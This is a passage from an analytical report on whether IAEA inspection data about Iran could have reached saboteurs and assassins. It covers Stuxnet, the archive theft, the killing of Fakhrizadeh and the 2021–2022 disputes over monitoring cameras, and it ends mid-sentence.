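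In 2024, De Volkskrant changed the identification to Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD had recruited him in 2005 at the request of the American and Israeli services. It told neither the Dutch government nor the parliamentary committee that oversees its work, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). De Volkskrant's sources included 19 employees of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, as Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet* noted.

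Some of the story is doubtful. One source said that van Sabben installed a water pump with the worm on it, but Langner replied that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* notes that earlier reports had the worm arriving on a USB stick. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates about two weeks after the attack, and it is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. Still, the code is consistent with an insider delivering the worm, because the early version could not spread by itself, so someone had to bring it to an engineer's computer. The 2009 version could spread through local networks and USB sticks, and contractors probably carried it into the plant without knowing.

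Nobody in these accounts is an inspector. A contractor with access to the machines would have been more useful to the attackers than an inspector, since he could have both brought out details of the equipment and taken the worm in.

### Counting the broken centrifuges

The attackers could not easily see what the worm had done, because the cascades were underground, hidden from satellites, and the worm was built to make its damage look like ordinary failure. But the Agency's quarterly reports listed how many cascades were running in each part of the plant.

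Albright and colleagues used these figures to estimate the damage. The plant had three modules of up to 18 cascades each, and the trouble was worst in the second, A26.

| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum but not enriching | With centrifuges disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
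| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Eleven cascades hold 1,804 centrifuges. Operators can disconnect a cascade while some of its machines still work, and Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000. That is more than a tenth of the 8,692 machines installed at the peak in November 2009. Officials close to the Agency said that up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges might fail in a normal year. At that rate the whole plant would have lost about 220 machines in three months, so the losses in A26 were well above normal.

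But the counts do not show why the centrifuges failed. Iran might have assembled the machines in A26 badly, although that would not explain why they took so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, which hid whatever effect the worm had. Albright and colleagues went no further than calling Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation". Ahmadinejad had admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

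The same institute concluded in a later report, which Iran Times quoted, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. The institute estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to normal wear, so losing another 1,000 to the worm would leave materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Langner estimated that the worm set the programme back by two years. He also counted about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, which suggests that Iran was not about to run out. The Agency's figures show that something went wrong at Natanz, but people who study them still disagree about how much it mattered.

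The figures would still have been useful to the attackers. Anyone could read in the report of 18 February 2010 that most of a module was out of action, and an attacker could use that to decide whether to continue, stop or try something else. Outsiders are known to have measured the damage from official reports, and the attackers may plausibly have done the same, though nobody has shown that they did.

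Planning the attack from the reports would have been much harder. They gave the number of cascades and showed which modules were running, which might help in choosing a target. But they did not discuss the converters, and centrifuge counts would not help a programmer take over a valve. The reports could be more useful for planning an air strike, because the number of machines in a hall is a fair guide to whether the hall is worth bombing.

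The Agency's report of November 2010 no longer gave figures for each module, which made it harder to locate damage inside the plant. It still showed that Iran had stopped enrichment across the whole Natanz plant that month. On the day the report was released, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was the reason.

### The cut power lines

By 2012 Iranian officials were objecting to the Agency's reporting as a whole. In June Iran complained that Western powers were turning the Agency into an intelligence service. Robert Wood, the acting American ambassador to the Agency, called the attack on the Agency's credibility "unfortunate" in RFE/RL's *U.S. IAEA Envoy Says Iran 'Not Fooling Anyone'* (2012).

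Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the bomb on his car in 2010, made a more specific complaint to the Agency's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, on 17 September. According to the text of his speech, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012), saboteurs used explosives on 17 August to cut the power lines from the city of Qom to Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, and early the next morning an inspector asked to make an unannounced inspection there. Abbasi-Davani asked whether the two events were connected, and who except an inspector could get in so quickly "to record and report failures". He said that saboteurs had attacked the lines to Natanz in the same way, and that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency".

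A power cut can break centrifuges, so a saboteur would have wanted to know what had happened inside. But Iran's safeguards agreement allows some unannounced inspections, and inspectors had plenty of reason to visit Fordow, which was enriching uranium to 20%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* described that work as the West's greatest worry. Abbasi-Davani did not say how often inspectors asked for unannounced visits, and without that figure the timing could easily be a coincidence. He named no infiltrator, and his suggestion that saboteurs might have entered the Agency is unsupported.

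His complaint about the reports was more convincing. He said that the Agency published the number of centrifuges, the amount of enriched uranium and its enrichment level, and that saboteurs could read all of it. On 20 May he had shown Amano a device with explosives hidden inside and asked the Agency to stop publishing the figures. He complained that the Director General's latest report was even more precise. He then told the conference that the plotters had learned from the Agency's reports that their attacks had failed. Iran apparently did not mind them learning that, but they would also have learned of a successful attack from the same reports.

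The IAEA's official record of the meeting summarises this passage differently and leaves out much of the complaint. In the speech, Abbasi-Davani mentions Stuxnet and says that the Agency reports everything it can observe "truthfully and with absolute honesty", which sounds sarcastic. In the record, he doesn't mention Stuxnet, and it is Iran that truthfully reports its figures to the Agency.

Amano met Abbasi-Davani on the day of the speech. The Agency's account of the meeting, IAEA (2012), covers the stalled talks on possible weapons work and does not mention sabotage. Naharnet reported that in October Amano told an audience at Chatham House, a London think tank, that the infiltration charge was "baseless" and that he had kept quiet to avoid dignifying it. Western diplomats said that Iran was trying to distract attention from the Agency's inquiry, according to IOL. They may have been right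 about the motive, but that did not resolve how much detail the reports needed.

A week after the speech, an Iranian member of parliament, Jahangirzadeh, accused Amano of passing nuclear secrets to Israel. He also said inspectors had spied for "Tel Aviv and Washington", The Jerusalem Post reported. He warned that Amano would be to blame if Iran cut its cooperation with the Agency. Deccan Herald noted that records showed only one visit by Amano to Israel as Director General, in August 2010. The visit is not evidence that he handed anything over, and the charge is unsupported.

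Iran did not carry out the threat at the time. Abbasi-Davani had said in his speech that it would keep meeting its obligations, and routine inspections went on. He did more damage that month when he told the newspaper *Al Hayat* that Iran had given out false information about its nuclear programme because of foreign spying, according to Physics Today's *Iran claims to provide false information about nuclear program because of spies* (2012). He did not say what was false or who had received it. If any of it went to the Agency, fear of leaks had made Iran's declarations less reliable even while the inspectors still had access. But a state that wanted to cheat could give the same excuse.

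### Tapped calls, leaked cables and a stolen address list

Iran had grounds for thinking that the Agency could not keep its business private. The clearest case involved Mohamed ElBaradei, Amano's predecessor. In December 2004, the Washington Post article *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer 2004) cited three American officials who said the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats. The administration wanted ElBaradei out and was searching the transcripts for something to use against him. The officials, who had read the transcripts, said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*). ElBaradei ran unopposed for a third term.

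Three American officials described the interception, so it counts as documented. When an Iranian diplomat spoke frankly to the head of the Agency on these calls, Washington could hear it too. The article does not say that the calls contained design information or the names of scientists. The Americans could also have tapped the Iranian end of the line, which better security in Vienna would not have prevented.

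The case against Amano comes from American diplomats. A State Department cable from October 2009, after his election but before he took office, described him as "solidly in the U.S. court" on important questions, including Iran. WikiLeaks released the cable late in 2010. Fox News reported that Amano would not discuss it and called his investigation of Iran factual and objective. Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path* said that Iran's accusation of bias had gained credibility.

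The cable is good evidence that Washington expected Amano's support, but it does not show that he passed on inspection data, so it does not support Jahangirzadeh's charge. A Director General who agreed with Washington might give more weight to American intelligence or write harsher reports without leaking secrets. The cable's description of him is also an American diplomat's summary, and diplomats like to tell their capital that an official is friendly.

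In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo, a Persian word for the swallow, published contact details for more than a hundred nuclear experts and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The Agency confirmed that the details had been stolen from one of its old servers, which it had already shut down. Amano said he did not believe that the thieves had taken confidential safeguards information. The break-in shows that outsiders could steal a list of e-mail addresses from the Agency, and it makes a theft of more sensitive files easier to imagine. But it is poor evidence that Israel was getting Iranian secrets from the Agency, because the thieves exposed the Agency's own contacts and aimed their demands at Israel.

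## Stolen archives, the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the law that cut inspections, 2018 to February 2021

On 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in a commercial district of Tehran. They had 6 hours and 29 minutes to disable the alarms, get through two doors, cut open dozens of safes and leave the city. *How Israel Stole Iran's Nuclear Secrets* (Sanger and Bergman, 2018) reports that they took half a ton of Iran's records of its nuclear weapons work. The Agency later asked about several places Iran had never declared, and Iran took the questions as proof that the inspectors were serving Israel.

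Israel found the warehouse by spying. Israel Hayom (2018) reported that, according to a senior Israeli official, Mossad identified it in February 2016 and kept it under surveillance. The official did not mention any help from the Agency. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that very few Iranians knew where the archive was, so an inspector is unlikely to have known.

According to Tobey in *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents*, the agents took about 55,000 pages and as many computer files, roughly a fifth of what Iran had stored there. Most of the material dates from 1999 to 2003, when Iran ran a weapons programme called Project AMAD under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Netanyahu presented the archive publicly in April 2018, and Israel then gave the Agency a full copy.

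Iran calls the documents fabricated. Researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center, who held differing views of the 2015 nuclear deal, examined samples in Israel in January 2019. They saw only what Israel chose to show them, but in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* they judged that the level of detail and the fit with public records made "a convincing case that the archive is real".

### Four undeclared places

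According to the Arms Control Association, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2018 that another Tehran warehouse, in the Turquz-Abad district, held equipment and material from the weapons programme, and he called on Amano to inspect it "immediately". Five days later, Amano (2018) replied in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that the Agency "does not take any information at face value". He said its staff reviewed information from third parties and compared it with everything else they had.

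Inspectors went to Turquz-Abad in February 2019. Satellite pictures had shown scraping and landscaping there since early November 2018, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. In July and August 2019 the Agency asked about three more places, where it suspected undeclared nuclear work around 2003.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) gives the results up to February 2021 but identifies the places only by number. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) name them in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*.

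| Place | What the Agency asked about | What inspectors did | Result by February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquz-Abad | Storage of nuclear material and equipment | Took samples in February 2019 | Uranium particles; Iran's explanation "not technically credible" |
| Lavisan-Shian | A drilled disc of uranium metal | Looked for the disc at a declared facility in September 2020, because Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004 | Inconclusive |
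| Varamin | Processing of uranium ore | Took samples in 2020 | Uranium particles; no answer from Iran |
| Marivan | Explosive tests and possible storage of nuclear material | Took samples in August 2020 | Uranium particles; no answer from Iran |

Iran at first refused to let inspectors into Varamin and Marivan. In January 2020 it wrote that it would "not recognize any allegation on past activities", as the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) records. Iran pointed out that the Board of Governors had closed its inquiry into Iran's past work in December 2015.

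Iran's envoy to the Agency, Kazem Gharib Abadi, made the fuller case to the Board on 17 June 2020. He argued that information from secret operations had no standing under the Agency's Statute and created no obligation for Iran (Gharib Abadi, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kazem Gharib Abadi*). He said no country would open its territory on the basis of allegations "provided by its own enemy", and he feared that each answer would only bring another allegation. He added that one of the two places was a farm and the other a desert, and that the events were more than 17 years old. Radio Farda (2020) reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, also objected to the use of information "obtained through espionage activities".

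The Agency answered that it checks information the same way for every state. In May 2020 it also gave Iran supporting material from open sources and from what Iran had told inspectors in 2003. The timing suggests it wasn't simply taking orders. It waited more than four months after Netanyahu's speech to visit Turquz-Abad, and more than a year after he unveiled the archive to ask about the other three places, and the uranium particles came from its own samples.

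But a government that chooses which documents to supply still influences inspectors, even if they check that the documents are true. Israel decided which files to take, and it had an interest in reopening a case that the Board had closed. It has also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't face the same questions about its own weapons. Iran had reason to complain that an enemy was helping to decide what the inspectors investigated. Still, the Agency could hardly have dropped the matter once inspectors had found uranium at a place Iran had not declared.

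In January 2021 Iran said only that it could find "no reason or basis" for some of the Turquz-Abad results. It later blamed saboteurs for the uranium particles found there and at Varamin. In a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that in May 2025 it had shown the Agency traces of sabotage. An enemy could plant uranium dust, but the Agency considered Iran's information insufficient.

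Iran gave way on access in August 2020, two months after the Board passed a resolution calling on it to cooperate. Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, went to Tehran and issued a joint statement with Iran. According to the statement, Iran was "voluntarily" giving the IAEA access to the two places (IAEA, 2020).

In this case the information had gone from Iran to Israel and then to the Agency, the opposite direction to the leaks Iran alleged. Some information also went back to Israel. An Israeli delegate spoke at the June 2020 Board meeting, and in March 2021 the Board made public the report that uranium had been found at three of the four places. Israel could therefore learn from the Agency's questions and samples that suspicions about those places had some basis. This is a documented case of the question-and-answer route. The information would have been little help in choosing targets, because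 Iran had already cleared or partly demolished those places.

### Iran's copies of the Agency's papers

The stolen archive also contained confidential Agency papers. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reports that Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained them between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the papers and discussed how to respond to the inspectors, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before a visit. In at least one document, they credited "intelligence methods" for getting the papers.

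Iran International reported that the notes are in Persian and show officials working out answers that would satisfy the inspectors. An official who knows what the Agency has already found can admit to that and keep quiet about the rest.

The story came from Israel, which had an interest in it because diplomats were trying to revive the 2015 nuclear deal, which Israel opposed. The Wall Street Journal based its account on documents it reviewed and on Middle Eastern intelligence officials. According to Crisis Group (2022), Israel released a set of the documents on 31 May 2022, six days after the article, and its prime minister, Naftali Bennett, said they proved that Iran had lied to the world.

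Three years later, in a report of 31 May 2025, the Agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. Iran called this slanderous and said the Agency had shown no proof, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Grossi said the matter dated back "a few years", so he may have meant a later leak than the one in the archive. The Agency has not published its evidence, but its finding and the annotated papers together are enough to count the leak to Iran as documented.

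It is less clear how Iran got the papers. Albright and colleagues note that those in the 2025 finding included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits. The Agency would have no reason to send such questions to the Board, so they probably came from its staff, its computers or an inspector's belongings. The 2004 to 2006 reports could also have come from an insider or a thief, or from a friendly diplomat whose government had received them.

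These leaks make Iran's suspicions more reasonable, though they are not evidence of a leak to Israel. If Iranian intelligence could get confidential papers out of the Agency, Israeli or American intelligence might have done the same. Some Iranian officials had known since about 2004 that the Agency could not keep all its secrets, years before Ahmadinejad accused it of handing over scientists' names.

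Iran gained the most from the documented leak, because it could prepare false answers and remove evidence. Inspection plans are kept secret to prevent this. Governments that share intelligence with the Agency also had cause to worry, since Grossi indicated that the documents in the 2025 finding included material from member states. They have to consider the safety of their sources before sharing papers that Iran might obtain.

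Israel eventually acquired confidential Agency papers about Iran from Iran's own warehouse. The papers were at least 11 years old by then.

### The killing of Fakhrizadeh

On 27 November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in Damavand, east of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit to the attack. He was the first Iranian nuclear scientist killed since Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012.

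Fakhrizadeh's importance was publicly known. The Security Council had named him 13 years before he was killed, and Netanyahu told viewers to remember Fakhrizadeh's name when presenting the archive in 2018. The archive contained records of the weapons programme Fakhrizadeh had led, so Israel had Iran's own files on his work as well as anything the Agency had published about him.

The attackers also needed to know which road Fakhrizadeh would take and when. Inspectors were an unlikely source, since Iran had refused to let the Agency interview him. Iran's intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, said that a member of Iran's armed forces had planned the killing. If Alavi was right, the attackers had help from someone with a much better chance than an inspector of learning how Fakhrizadeh travelled.

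In its official account of the killing, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran did not accuse the Agency of leaking anything about Fakhrizadeh. It said there was clear evidence that Israel was responsible, and complained that certain countries and "relevant international organizations" had stayed silent about the killing and recent sabotage at Natanz. That complaint does not involve any of the five routes by which inspection data could reach an attacker.

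Iran may have meant that the Agency made Fakhrizadeh a target by naming him in its official reports. The Agency did publish his name, but only after the Security Council had. The idea that the Agency supplied information about his movements is unsupported.

### The December 2020 law

On 1 December, four days after the killing, parliament approved the outlines of a bill to expand enrichment and restrict inspection. According to Iran News' *Majlis Okays Outlines of Strategic Action Plan to Counter Sanctions*, 251 of the 260 members present voted for it. The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, approved the bill the next day, and the speaker of parliament sent it to the government at once.

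NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives the full text in English. The main deadlines were:

- at once, begin producing uranium enriched to 20%, at least 120 kg a year
- within two months, stop all inspection beyond the safeguards agreement unless Iran had obtained sanctions relief
- within three months, start running at least 1,000 IR-2M centrifuges, a more advanced model than the IR-1
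- within five months, open a uranium metal plant at Isfahan
- within a year, have 1,000 of the still newer IR-6 centrifuges

The inspection clause, Article 6, set demanding conditions. The other parties to the nuclear deal had to meet their commitments in full, banking relations had to return to normal, and Iran had to be free to export oil and bring the money home. Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia could not deliver all this alone, because the main obstacle was American sanctions. Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Joe Biden, who was due to take office in January 2021, would have about five weeks before the deadline.

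President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the bill because it would harm diplomacy. But Article 8 made the president and other officials responsible for carrying out the law in full, and Article 9 made refusal a crime.

Most of the evidence suggests that parliament cut inspections because of sanctions. The law's title refers to lifting sanctions, and Article 6 would have let inspections continue if Iran had started to receive money from sanctions relief. Parliament would have had little reason to keep inspectors in return for oil sales if its main worry had been that they were helping assassins. Tasnim's *Iran’s Parliament Ratifies Outlines of Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* reported that after the vote on the outlines, the speaker, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, told Iran's enemies that "the one-way game is over". Shahriar Heidari, vice-chairman of parliament's national security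 commission, later said that the main aim had been to lift sanctions, according to Iran News.

Heidari also said that Iran would expel the Agency's inspectors if sanctions remained, but the law left inspections under the safeguards agreement in place.

Security played a smaller part in the law. A note to Article 3 required the atomic energy organisation, when choosing where to put the new centrifuges, to follow the standards of the Passive Defense Organization, which protects Iranian infrastructure against attack. This is the law's only security provision, and it deals with bombs and sabotage rather than leaks. Iran's explanatory note listed the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the sabotage at Natanz among its grievances, after several paragraphs on sanctions. The killing came shortly before the vote and probably helped the bill pass, as it made further concessions to foreign governments harder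 to defend. But neither the law nor the explanatory note claims that inspectors had passed on information.

### What stopped on 23 February 2021

The law took effect on 25 December 2020. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the Agency that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February, two months after the law took effect by the Iranian calendar. The measures included the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants. Grossi was in Tehran for talks on 20 and 21 February, but Iran still stopped the measures.

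The Agency lost the Protocol's right of access to places outside the declared facilities. Inspectors had used the Protocol's access rights 33 times in Iran in 2019, by Gharib Abadi's count. They had also relied on the Protocol when they asked to visit Varamin and Marivan, as he had reminded the Board. If Israel or anyone else pointed to another suspect building, the Agency would have a much weaker legal basis for asking to see it. This suited the Iranian government, which objected to inspections based on Israeli intelligence, although parliament had passed the law mainly because of sanctions.

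Routine inspection continued on a large scale. Gharib Abadi said there were 432 inspections in 2019, and Iran's 2025 letter cites an Agency figure of 493 for 2024. These inspections covered declared plants, where a state is least likely to hide anything. Inspectors also lost access to new recordings from some of their cameras because Iran kept the recordings.

Iran and the Agency disagreed about whether Iran could stop applying modified Code 3.1. In its 2025 letter, Iran argued that the code was one of the voluntary measures attached to the 2015 nuclear deal, so Iran could stop applying it when the other side didn't meet its commitments. When Iran first gave notice, the Agency replied that the safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending the code. Iran had first accepted the code in 2003, twelve years before the deal, so it is hard to treat the code as merely part of the deal.

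## Disputes over cameras and inspectors, 2021 to 2024

On 23 February 2021 the Agency lost its right to go beyond Iran's declared plants, but its cameras kept filming under an arrangement that Grossi had made in Tehran two days earlier. Iran would keep the recordings from the cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the Agency would get them only if a political agreement revived the deal.

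### The recordings Iran kept

The December 2020 law left Grossi little room to negotiate. The joint statement of 21 February, printed in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), calls the arrangement a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" and limits it to three months. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the footage if the United States lifted sanctions within that time. Otherwise the footage would be "deleted forever", according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace.

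The Agency hoped to use the recordings later to fill the gap in its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material and equipment are. Iran complied with its own law and gained something to trade. The arrangement also reduced the risk of leaks, perhaps by accident, because no new pictures from these cameras went to Vienna, where someone could have stolen them.

Before 23 February, Iran declared how many centrifuge rotor tubes it made, and how many bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. The Agency's inspectors checked the stock. This monitoring already had one gap, because Iran was making some tubes from carbon fibre that the Agency had not kept under continuous surveillance. After 23 February, Iran stopped making the declarations.

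Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly, but they could no longer request daily access. They also lost the readings from instruments that monitored enrichment while the plants were running, so they could verify enriched uranium only after Iran had removed it from the process. The Agency could therefore only estimate the stockpile at the end of August 2021, which it put at 2,441.3 kg.

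Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month on 24 May. Four days later Iran wrote that the arrangement had expired, but that it would keep the data for up to another month. The IAEA reported on 7 September that Grossi had received only informal indications after 24 June that the cameras were still running. Cameras that do not regularly send data to Vienna need servicing at least every three months, so these were due by around 24 August. Inspectors serviced them almost a month late, on 20 to 22 September, after Grossi and Eslami had met in Tehran. The two had agreed that the storage media would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals (IAEA report, 26 September).

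Iran did not carry out its threat to delete all the recordings, but it did not hand them over either, because the nuclear deal was not revived. In September 2023, AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceWar, that the Agency still had no access to any data its cameras had recorded since February 2021.

### The explosion at Natanz

On 11 April 2021, five days after Iran and the United States began indirect talks on the deal, an explosion hit the power supply of the underground centrifuges at Natanz. Alireza Zakani, who ran the Iranian parliament's research centre, said the blast had destroyed "thousands of centrifuges" and that 300 pounds (about 136 kg) of explosives had entered the plant inside equipment Iran had sent abroad for repair. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif blamed Israel, and the White House denied any American part, according to a timeline in The Iran Primer. On 17 April Iran began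 enriching uranium to 60%.

If Zakani was right, the attackers got in through Iran's supply chain. They needed to know which equipment was going abroad and where in the plant it would go when it came back. A repair firm or an Iranian purchasing office would know that better than an inspector. Zakani did not accuse the Agency.

Iran nevertheless kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a limited period, citing safety and security. During that time the Agency could not see for itself how many machines had broken, and neither could anyone who relied on its reports. Abbasi-Davani had complained in 2012 that saboteurs used those reports to check their results.

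### The attack on the Karaj workshop

The next target was a workshop in the TESA complex at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Four Agency cameras covered it. Iran International reported that a drone struck the site on 23 June 2021, in an attack widely attributed to Israel. Nobody claimed responsibility. Iran at first said it had foiled the attack, but satellite images showed damage to the roof, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021).

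Iran removed all four cameras. The Agency asked to check them on 9 July and again on 12 August, but inspectors did not see them until 4 September. One was in pieces, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three of them and sealed the media without examining the contents. The storage medium and recording unit of the wrecked camera were missing from the remains that Iran showed them.

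Grossi said he had doubts about this. In Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*, an unnamed official of Iran's atomic energy organisation replied that the sabotage had also destroyed the storage device. An explosion strong enough to wreck a camera could wreck its memory too, but one would expect some fragments to remain, and Iran had collected other parts of the same camera.

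Iranian officials gave several reasons for not letting the Agency install new cameras. After meeting members of parliament in September, Eslami said cameras were unnecessary because the other parties to the nuclear deal had not kept their commitments (The Pioneer, *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). This reason was political and unrelated to spying. On 26 September Iran turned inspectors away from the Karaj workshop. Gharib Abadi, its envoy to the Agency, said the September agreement did not cover the site, which was "still under security and judicial investigations" (EA WorldView, 2021).

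Grossi called the refusal contrary to the agreement. The disputed sentence allowed inspectors to "service the identified equipment and replace their storage media". Iran could argue that this did not cover new cameras where the old ones were gone, but Iran had removed the old ones itself, and the Agency had been asking since August for cameras to be in place before production resumed.

On 28 October, Iran wrote to the Agency that it had no legal duty to accept replacement cameras and was looking into whether "the terrorists" had used the Agency's cameras to help them attack the complex. Grossi rejected the idea "categorically" and offered to let Iran examine the cameras with Agency staff present. Davenport (2021) noted in *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* that Iran had refused inspectors entry twice more that month.

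The workshop was apparently operating again during the investigation. Officials told The Wall Street Journal in November that it had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The newspaper found no evidence that Iran was diverting them to a secret plant. On 1 December the Agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow with 166 advanced IR-6 machines. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that when a journalist asked Grossi whether these had come from Karaj, he said "it would be a logical conclusion". Iran may sincerely have feared the cameras, but their absence also let it make enough centrifuges for a cascade with no one counting them.

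The Biden administration said it would call a special meeting of the Board if Iran did not settle the matter by the end of the year. On 15 December Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement, which the IAEA published the same day. The IAEA would show Iran a sample camera on 19 December and install replacements at Karaj before the end of the month. Masterson cites a report that the IAEA finished on time. The recordings from the old and new cameras stayed in Iran.

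### Could the cameras have helped the attackers?

The Agency's newer camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System, keeps its optical sensor and most important electronics in a protected core. The housing around the core shows whether someone has tried to open it, and batteries keep the camera running for long periods without outside power. According to the IAEA, three layers of cryptography protect the data. Encryption makes the pictures unreadable without the key. Authentication adds a code calculated from the picture and a secret key, so if someone alters the picture, the code no longer matches.

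Many of these features protect the Agency against the state it is inspecting. A broken seal is a sign that someone may have opened the camera, and authentication stops a plant's operator from replacing the day's footage with footage that shows less activity. Iran, however, worried that the device could send pictures to an outsider.

Some IAEA cameras send pictures out of the plant, and the agency's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* counts about 420 with a remote connection to headquarters. But Grossi said that the cameras in Iran had no means of sending data once installed, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021). At a press conference in Vienna on 17 December 2021, he showed reporters the batteries and data storage in a sample camera. He said that a cyberattack was impossible because the camera was "not connected" to a network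 or computer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera*.

Earlier correspondence supports Grossi. In August, more than two months before Iran's letter about terrorists, he asked for access to service the cameras, citing the three-month limit. That limit applies to equipment that does not regularly transmit to Vienna.

Grossi overstated the cameras' security when he said that they "cannot be violated by anybody". Tamper checks show an inspector that someone has opened a camera, but they don't prevent it from being opened. He also said that the model was commercially available, according to Lokmat Times' *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021). A foreign intelligence service could therefore study it. Someone with access to a camera before its installation could in principle hide a transmitter inside,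 but this would require an accomplice at the Agency or at a supplier, or a break-in that left no trace.

The December agreement gave Iran a chance to look for such a device. Iranian security and judicial officials could analyse the sample camera and the accompanying technical information in the presence of inspectors. Kamalvandi, the atomic energy organisation's spokesman, told IRNA (2021) that Agency experts would answer the officials' questions, and that Iran could not open the cameras without the Agency's agreement. Grossi told Iran International that he did not treat the request as an insult, because other countries routinely checked cameras before installation.

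A clean sample would not prove that the four cameras at Karaj were clean. But the Iranian outlet Nournews, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said Iran had completed judicial and security checks on those cameras too. None of the Iranian statements about the checks mentions a transmitter or any other sign of hacking, and Iran let the Agency install four more cameras. Iran may have done this to avoid the Board meeting, but if it had found a spying device, it would have had strong reason to show it to the Board.

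The charge that the attackers used the cameras is unsupported. Live pictures would have required a transmitter, and nobody has found one. The Agency could not have leaked recent footage either, because it had received none since February, four months before the attack.

The Agency had monitored the workshop until February 2021, and its staff knew the equipment and production lines well. Someone could plausibly have stolen its earlier pictures and learned where the machines stood, but Iran's letter did not allege this and no evidence shows that it happened. The attackers did not need a camera to find the building. Israel National News reported that, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times, the factory was on a list of targets that Israel had shown Washington in early 2020.

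Iran's later behaviour suggests that it had stopped worrying about the cameras, or had never worried much. By 4 April 2022 it had moved all the machines for making rotor tubes and bellows from Karaj to Natanz. They were under Agency seals and could not run. On 9 April Iran asked the Agency to install cameras at Natanz, and the machines were due to start work four days later, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) of 14 April. Iran still kept the recordings, which may have been enough to reassure it.

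### The removal of the cameras and the lost centrifuge count

That cooperation lasted less than two months. On 30 May 2022 Grossi reported that Iran had not given technically credible answers about the uranium at three undeclared sites. The Board passed a resolution on 8 June, which the Arms Control Association calls necessary. In a letter the same day, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the monitoring equipment that its safeguards agreement did not require. The IAEA reported on 9 June that this equipment consisted of 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant.

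About 40 cameras covered by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran's choice of which cameras to remove followed a legal distinction that parliament had made in 2020. If Iran had removed cameras because it feared they helped attackers, it would have had as much reason to worry about the 40 it kept, some of which were presumably in more sensitive places than a workshop. The passages of the letter that the Agency quoted do not mention espionage.

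Until then the Agency could still hope to fill most of the gaps in its knowledge. It had lost some of the Karaj data and could not be certain that the workshop had been idle before the new cameras were installed. But it could have used the surviving recordings to test whether Iran's eventual declarations were consistent. Grossi gave Iran three to four weeks to put the equipment back before this check also became much harder, but Iran did not do so.

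The most serious loss was the centrifuge count. In principle the sum is simple:

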